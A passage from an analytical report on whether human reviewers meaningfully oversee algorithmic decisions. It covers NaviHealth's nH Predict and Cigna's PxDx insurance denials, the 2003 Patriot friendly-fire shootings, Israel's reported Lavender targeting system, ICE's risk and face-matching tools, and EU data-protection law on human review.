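A case manager can therefore depart from the prediction by scheduling a review for after the predicted date or by approving more days, and a medical director can do so by approving a stay that the case manager has referred. In principle this favours the patient, because a nurse can extend a stay alone but ending payment also requires a physician. Sweden's employment service and Allegheny County instead required a second person's approval for some departures from the system.

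Former case managers described less freedom. They told Ross and Herman that most of their requests to extend a stay were denied, which suggests they did not think they could approve the extra days themselves. Until November 2023, internal rules also barred front-line staff from approving skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in a nursing home. These requests had to go to a physician, and staff said the physicians almost always denied them. NaviHealth disputed this, saying the cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise, but it also said it did not know its denial rates. One employee recalled thinking "You tied our hands so tight" when managers lifted the rules.

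Case managers were also short of time. One had 27 patients, and 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that increase cuts the time for each patient from about 89 minutes to 60, including time to gather records, attend meetings and talk to families. Physicians may also have been rushed. When staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager said the company was unaware of this complaint and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

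UnitedHealth says that new medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks and learn to apply Medicare's criteria under an expert's direction, so the physicians' training does not look thin, at least in length. It should help them judge whether a patient qualifies for more care. Case managers also need to know for which kinds of patient the prediction tends to be too short.

### From a guide to a target

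In their first article, Ross and Herman described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

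UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's case. According to former employees, managers then began to push back when staff tried to keep patients past the predicted date, and questioned whether those who repeatedly did so needed retraining. In internal messages from 2021, case managers complained that NaviHealth had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. These case managers did not defer to the algorithm. They noticed a problem, gathered evidence and made a recommendation, but were blocked.

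Ross and Herman then obtained documents that set numerical targets. In 2022, case managers were to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. For 2023, the target was "<1% overall". A presentation shared with a larger group of employees showed monthly results against the new target.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said she was fired in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Two other former case managers, who remained anonymous, also described pressure to meet the target. Their accounts of discipline are weaker evidence than the company documents, because people who leave a company on bad terms may remember it harshly, and Lynch gave other reasons for her firing besides the target.

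Another document gave staff a response to use when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the prediction was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence. The answer could justify an override by showing how the patient differs from the average, but unless the case manager is free to act on it, the question only helps her win the argument.

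### Four hours or several days

For a patient like Walter, 1% of the prediction is 0.166 days, or about four hours. If the target had applied to each patient separately, one extra night would have exceeded it, and case managers would have had almost no practical discretion to extend a stay.

But it applied to the total days across a case manager's patients. In Ross and Herman's example, if the algorithm allots 100 days to ten patients, they can stay up to 101 days in total. A case manager could therefore give one patient several more days if the others left on time, and more still if some left early. The table shows the difference for a caseload of 27 patients, each predicted to stay 16.6 days.

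| Extra time allowed | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| If it applied to each patient | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| For all 27 patients together | 13.4 days | 4.5 days |

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If one of the 27 patients left after three days, that would free 13.6 days for the others, three times the allowance. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If the company left them out that year, the 1% target may have been less of a tightening than it appears.

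A target for total days can still put heavy pressure on an individual case manager. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, and patients' needs typically differ from its predictions by about eight days in either direction (the standard deviation). A case manager with 27 patients at a time would see about 600 in a year. Even if she gave every patient exactly the right number of days, chance would put her over a 3% target in about 6% of years and over a 1% target in about 31%. In those years, she could meet the target only by ending some stays too early.

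NaviHealth's spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures. Chance would have little effect on a figure based on hundreds of thousands of patients. However, the target appeared in a document listing an individual case manager's goals, and Lynch said supervisors held her to it personally. The spokesperson also said that when case managers missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons and would not judge them on this number alone. That would be reasonable if supervisors accepted "the patient was still ill" as a reason, but former staff said they did not.

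### What the target shows about discouragement and harm

The documents show that NaviHealth measured its staff by how closely stays matched the algorithm, and that it set a smaller margin in 2023. They are good evidence of discouragement, because an extension counted against a case manager whether or not the patient needed it. In the incentive model, this discourages every override, including those that correct the algorithm's mistakes. Case managers could miss the target only by letting patients stay too long, so the pressure was toward shorter stays.

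The 1% target's effect on case managers' decisions is less certain. Those in the presentation met the target early in 2023 but had gone over the limit it set by the summer, so they did not follow the algorithm exactly. Measuring the effect would require comparing extensions for similar patients before and after each change in the target.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to deny care or encourages staff to do so. NaviHealth says that the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations" and that physicians make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. Even if physicians have the formal authority, the algorithm may still have considerable influence. UnitedHealth's court filing says that case managers use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. Payment can end at such a review, so the prediction affects when a patient risks losing it. Medicare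 requires periodic assessments, so some schedule is unavoidable, and the company says that case managers use their clinical judgement to set it.

It is even harder to tell whether patients were worse off. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and many people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. One former case manager supported the algorithm for this reason. Executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, but we can't tell from the savings whether patients needed the care they lost.

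Whether a decision was wrong also depends on the standard used to judge it. Lynch had a 78-year-old patient recovering from knee surgery who could not climb the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the steps sitting down. The nursing home's head of rehabilitation said he could not do so safely. But Lynch thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay. Keeping him might have been better for him but a mistake under the coverage rules.

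Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery when NaviHealth began denying coverage about six weeks into his stay. His wife won two appeals and lost the third. He came home with a fever, could not recognise her the next morning and spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Daily nursing might have caught the infection sooner, but one case cannot show how often early discharge leads to harm.

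NaviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs. The target would also make such a study difficult, because if staff work to discharge patients on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate regardless of how much care the patients needed. Even an accurate prediction would only describe how long similar people stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley professor, pointed out that patients leave nursing homes for reasons such as lack of money or poor insurance, so an algorithm trained on their stays will reflect these inequalities. A better test would compare hospital readmissions among patients with similar predictions under the looser and tighter targets.

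### Fifty denials in ten seconds

At Cigna, the main constraint on reviewers was time. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment acceptable. An algorithm flags claims that do not match the list, and medical directors sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

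Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the rejections would have taken about 100 hours in total. ProPublica attributes the average to company documents but does not explain the calculation. The former doctor's description implies only 0.2 seconds per claim, perhaps because it leaves out the time between batches.

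According to an internal Cigna spreadsheet, one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so even if the 1.2-second average is wrong, she could not have read the files for all these claims. This assumes that the spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

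One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna said the test had not been medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his file and decided in his favour, as a reviewer who opened it at the start could have done.

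Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct codes. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, although they can leave patients with the bill. Cigna denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. The number of claims the system approves is unclear, so the 300,000 denials do not give a denial rate.

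Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, defended it more frankly. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, that the list identified treatment Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months.

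The sums help explain why Cigna did not hire them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. Before PxDx, Cigna had therefore paid for the test without looking at the file. Signing denials in batches made it cheap to refuse claims too small to justify a doctor's time.

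If the list is sound, many of these denials may have been correct. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot find the exceptions, so the doctor's signature adds no protection beyond the list. Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to approve any claim but almost no discretion in practice. A target or a reprimand would have made little difference to them.

### Why reversals on appeal are weak evidence

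Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on the claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. The plaintiffs make that claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet proved it.

Even if the reversal figure is right, it describes only the denials that people appealed. According to the same complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals, and 18 would succeed at a 90% reversal rate. Nobody would have appealed the other 9,980, so the true number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

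Patients with strong evidence, or with a relative who can make many phone calls, are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. The same patient can also be counted more than once. Michelle Freed, whose mother was in a nursing home in California, said NaviHealth issued a new denial about a week after each successful appeal. NaviHealth said there can be good reasons for repeated denials, such as when an obstacle to going home has been removed.

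The complaint takes its 0.2% appeal rate from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gives the same rate for more than 49 million denials in 2021. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services in 2022, up from about 96,000 in 2020. These counts do not give an appeal rate without the number of terminations, and enrolment was also rising.

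A denial can also be wrong even when an appeal fails. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealth ended payment shortly afterwards. She lost her first two appeals, one to the insurer and one to an outside reviewer, before a judge ordered UnitedHealth to pay in full. By then she had gone home, and the bill was almost $40,000. If she had stopped after the second appeal, her denial would have been recorded as correct.

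A wrong denial is not the same as a wrong prediction. If 1,000 predictions led to 100 denials and 90 of those were wrong, the algorithm would have contributed to wrong denials in 9% of cases, not 90%. High reversal rates are a reason to investigate, and they show that some patients were denied payment they were owed. To estimate how many, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

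### What the courts have decided

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, Cigna members allege that the insurer's PxDx system violates California's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The Hospitalist reports that their complaint, filed in federal court in California, gives an average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim, the same figure as ProPublica. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the central question is whether an algorithm can carry out the individual review that state law requires, or only a human can.

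*Barrows v. Humana* concerns the use of nH Predict for Humana's Medicare Advantage members. Ross and Herman describe one of the families involved, that of 80-year-old Susan Hagood. Humana stopped paying for her nursing care after two weeks, while she was still incapacitated, and an administrative law judge rejected the family's appeal. Humana says only physicians deny coverage. NaviHealth's staff also managed care for Humana, so its targets may have affected patients like Hagood, but they are not evidence of what Humana told its own employees.

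In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

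UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance targets were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of case managers and medical directors. The company must also produce records of how it developed and oversaw nH Predict, but not the source code or underlying data.

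The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth points out that the investigation also covered other automated tools, so the algorithm may not account for the whole increase. The court did not determine what caused the increase, and it expressly deferred deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

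On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated the same day, gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not establish how many denials were medically wrong. The disciplinary records may be more useful for understanding oversight. They begin before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, so they could show whether case managers who kept patients past the predicted date became more likely to be punished after the purchase, as former staff say and the company denies.

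## Inquiries into weapons and immigration enforcement

A missile operator may have only seconds to question what the computer reports, and a strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone. The best-documented case concerns Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

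### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that answers a coded radio signal. They got no reply, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

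The crew therefore did check, but their query only repeated part of the computer's evidence, because the computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Other evidence was hard to get because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an error made without accessible contrary evidence is not automation bias.

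The board put the time for the decision at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings for the Army, put it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Although the two figures may not measure the same interval, the board's is better supported. The board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing and does not explain it.

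The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which discouraged them from using all the time they had. Waiting was also dangerous, because if the symbol had been right, the missile would have struck the crew's own battery.

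The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on recognising the threats Iraq posed or spotting false alarms. The board listed training as one of several contributory factors, and was more confident about the effect of some than of others.

| Factor | What the board concluded |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not reply | A reply would have prevented the shooting |
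| The crew fired early, as doctrine taught | After a delay, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| The battery had poor communications | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode | This made the accident more likely |
| The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad | They should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat |

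Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible, since a working IFF would have saved the Tornado without any change in training, and a crew practised at spotting false alarms might have saved it even with the IFF broken.

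### The F/A-18

After the first shooting, commanders added a human check. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires at a target unless an operator stops it.

In April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, a step that commanders had added for human control. The director meant only to prepare, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what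 the order would do.

Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft. In both accounts, people at several sites accepted the same mistake. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all depend on the same faulty data, and they may even reassure each other.

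An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, because Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight and the director had not done so. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The director may have been in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the reprimand was for accepting a wrong classification, so it is not an example of blame asymmetry. In the Patriot units, the discouragement came from training and doctrine.

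### Eighteen per cent of firings

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted at least eight of the nine attempts to intercept missiles as successful, and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

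The same system could look reliable and still be wrong in 18% of its firings, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two mistaken shootings amount to one for every 20,500 flights. But there were only nine genuine missiles to engage, so two of the eleven firings were mistakes. A crew told that the computer almost never confuses a friendly aircraft with a missile could easily conclude that a missile on the screen was almost certainly real.

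The type of alarm mattered too. When crews engaged a target that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, the classification was right nine times out of ten. The Tornado was the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and that classification was wrong. One case cannot establish an error rate, and these figures leave out any alarms on which crews held their fire. But they illustrate why "trust the system" was poor guidance, because crews needed to know which classifications to trust and which to check again.

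Deferring to the system is easier to justify in a heavy missile attack. Hawley accepts that people who tried to approve every shot against a large salvo could be overwhelmed, and he does not oppose highly automated air defence. The Defense Science Board likewise thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

### Why Hawley blames the organisation

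Hawley begins with Patriot's software. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are easier to misread. The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision, and its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

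The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. It had good reason to automate more, because ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control each step of an interception. But according to Hawley, apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced the experience and training of its crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the people who wrote the training and operating procedures did not receive this information.

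Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Army concluded that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". This is deskilling as Bainbridge described it, but the Army inferred the loss from how officers trained and what went wrong, and nobody appears to have tested the same officers before and after.

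The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised training for stressing "rote drills" over judgement and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews who performed the drills well looked ready for combat, but drills with known right answers don't show whether a crew can judge an ambiguous radar track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even though the crew can still override it.

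Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had a personal interest in being proved right. The early warning also makes his explanation more convincing, because he didn't construct it after the event. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the old paper had predicted everything that happened. But it is easier to predict that accidents will happen than to predict how many, and Hawley admits that his field is very weak at predicting numbers and timing.

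The inquiries agree that training contributed, but they could not determine how much. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and its list of shortfalls began with the IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. No crew with longer training faced the same false alarm, so there is no direct comparison. Still, the evidence on training is closer to a causal explanation than most evidence from offices, because the RAF board traced how one crew's training led to one decision and considered what would have happened if the crew had waited.

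### What the Army changed

In the first change, made after the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. Hawley notes that, luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to shoot down. The restriction prevented more mistaken shootings but left troops exposed, and similar rules were still in force in 2017.

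The U.S. Army also reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. According to Hawley, the Army came to accept that the system is not always right and added more oversight to firing decisions. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification. This may help, since people in a small experiment by Bahner and colleagues checked an aid more after seeing it fail. But the Army did not make training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient.

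In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The software had fixed many of the problems from Iraq, and the Army was trying out a larger command post because it no longer considered two people in a van enough. Hawley's team had warned before the test that the unit was completing its training sessions without reaching the required performance. The result suggests that better software was not enough for poorly prepared crews, but no well-prepared crew used the same software for comparison, so the test could not separate the effects of software and preparation.

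### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described a far larger use of automated recommendations. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that a machine-learning system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

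About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". He checked only whether the person was a man, usually by voice, because the militant groups' armed wings have no women.

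The check could catch very few errors. The officers described Lavender marking police officers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. All of them would pass a check that the target was male. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people were not militants and five of those were women. The check would remove the five and leave 95 errors. Listening to the voice for ten minutes would not help, because the speaker's sex is almost no evidence of whether he is a militant. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence would accumulate at a rate close to zero.

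The caseload B. described does not by itself explain why each check was so short. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, although other duties, such as assessing the danger to civilians, may have filled his day. He attributed the short checks to the protocol, which officers relaxed once they believed that Lavender was usually right, and to superiors who demanded more targets. "They really shouted at us," he said. On his account, the procedure never required reviewers to do the work that might have led to an override.

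At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. More thorough checks of ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, or roughly 77 officers working eight-hour days for ten days. Even ten minutes may be far too little, since the officers described the earlier procedure for approving a single target as complex and lengthy. The army could have assigned more staff or checked fewer targets, but if the officers are right, it accepted more errors instead.

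Two of them defended that choice. One thought a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could make human judgement worse, and a reviewer who overrode Lavender on instinct might have added errors. That is a reason not to rely on unaided intuition, but it does not explain why nobody should look at the intelligence on a particular person before killing him.

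The 90% figure is also a weak basis for trust, mainly because the army reportedly lowered the rating needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets. Accuracy measured at one cut-off does not carry over to a lower one, which brings in people who look less like known militants. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a sample of 300 gives a tolerable margin of about three percentage points either way. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, and one officer said that the boundary of affiliation was vague.

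### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

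Some of the disagreement may come from the gap between rules and practice. A directive can require an independent examination while officers spend 20 seconds on a target, just as Cigna's doctors could have formal authority over claims whose files they never opened. But the two accounts also conflict about the rules themselves, because the officers said they were not required to examine the intelligence behind a junior target and the military says they were.

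Some of the military's earlier statements fit poorly with its denial. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre gave a lecture in 2023 describing a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks them. He was discussing an operation in 2021 and stressed that people make the final decisions, so the lecture does not prove how officers used Lavender. An article archived by the AI Incident Database reports that in November 2023 the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), which compares the two accounts, finds that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce more targets.

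RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding is about what goes into the tools and does not confirm how long anyone spent reviewing the results.

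The 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work. His account is somewhat credible because he was not attacking the system and the description does not flatter him. But it is weaker evidence than the NaviHealth targets, which appeared in company documents, and one account cannot establish an average for the whole army.

It is even harder to say how many deaths a better review would have prevented. The officers also described decisions to bomb people at home with their families, to use unguided bombs, and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military denies that it approves strikes by such categories. If the officers are right, many civilians died in attacks on people whom Lavender had identified correctly, and a more careful identity check would not have saved them. Separating the effect of poor review from the effect of these decisions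 would require a record of who was wrongly marked, who was then attacked, and what the unread intelligence contained.

No official account from 2026 appears to report how many people review targets or how long they spend on each one. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 column from the Financial Times, warns that militaries are cutting the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, but it does not give those figures either. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether reviewers have enough time to exercise the human control that is promised.

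### Detention scores and face matches

Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that estimates whether a person is likely to abscond or endanger the public. It originally recommended either detention or release, but Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017. An ICE spokesman said that staff could still override the tool.

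Removing release from the tool's two possible recommendations changed what counted as an override, so override rates from before and after the change are not comparable. Suppose the tool used to recommend release for 30 people in every 100 and officers always agreed, so the override rate was zero. To release the same 30 people after the change, officers would have to override 30 recommendations. Their formal authority and their opinion of each person would be the same, but each release would now go against the tool's recommendation, and somebody might have to defend it.

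In a lawsuit filed in 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders said that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of people it rated low-risk before mid-2017 and about 3% afterwards. The incentive model would predict a fall if release suddenly required an override. But the government also adopted a much stricter detention policy in 2017, and officers following it would have released fewer people whatever the tool recommended, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the tool from that of the policy.

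More recently, ICE gave officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said they also told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, and it does not show how officers behave on the street.

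If the account is accurate, the policy discards evidence from outside the system, which is what the Patriot crew lacked. A birth certificate could expose a false match, but an officer who ignored one under such a policy would not necessarily be showing automation bias, because the agency would have told him it did not count.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that ICE was also shortening its training. The agency had cut five weeks of Spanish lessons, and new recruits would spend about eight weeks at its academy. Neither that report nor Thompson's statement links the shorter course to a mistaken match. To establish a link, an investigator would have to examine one mistaken arrest as the RAF board examined the Tornado case, determining what the officer saw and had learned to do, and whether different training would probably have changed the decision.

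## What the law asks of a human reviewer, and how it can be checked

Some laws on automated decisions restrict those that software makes alone, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a person was really involved. Others require a person to oversee the software or to review a decision afterwards. Under both kinds of law, an organisation saves money if a quick signature counts as human review, so legislators, courts and regulators have had to define what counts. They have written far more about reviewers' competence and authority than about how much time they have.

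### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR binds companies and most public bodies, while a separate directive covers the police.

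Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee click "accept" on every case. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for the review.

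In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, beyond the fact that they reviewed the cases.

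The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

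The bank was always free to lend, so this test concerns practical discretion rather than formal authority. It also gives the override rate some legal weight. A court need not establish why the rate is low, because even a score that is always right can strongly determine the outcome. On this reading, Polish job-centre profiles, which counsellors changed in fewer than one case in 25, might well have counted as automated decisions. The court did not say how often a recipient must follow a score before the recipient "draws strongly" on it, so offices with override rates of 10% or 20% are harder to classify.

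In its guidance on human intervention, published for consultation in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority pays more attention to working conditions and says that time pressure can make a review meaningless. The EDPS also tells organisations to give reviewers enough time, and suggests that they should presume the system is deciding by itself where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, but the advice resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA.

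### The AI Act

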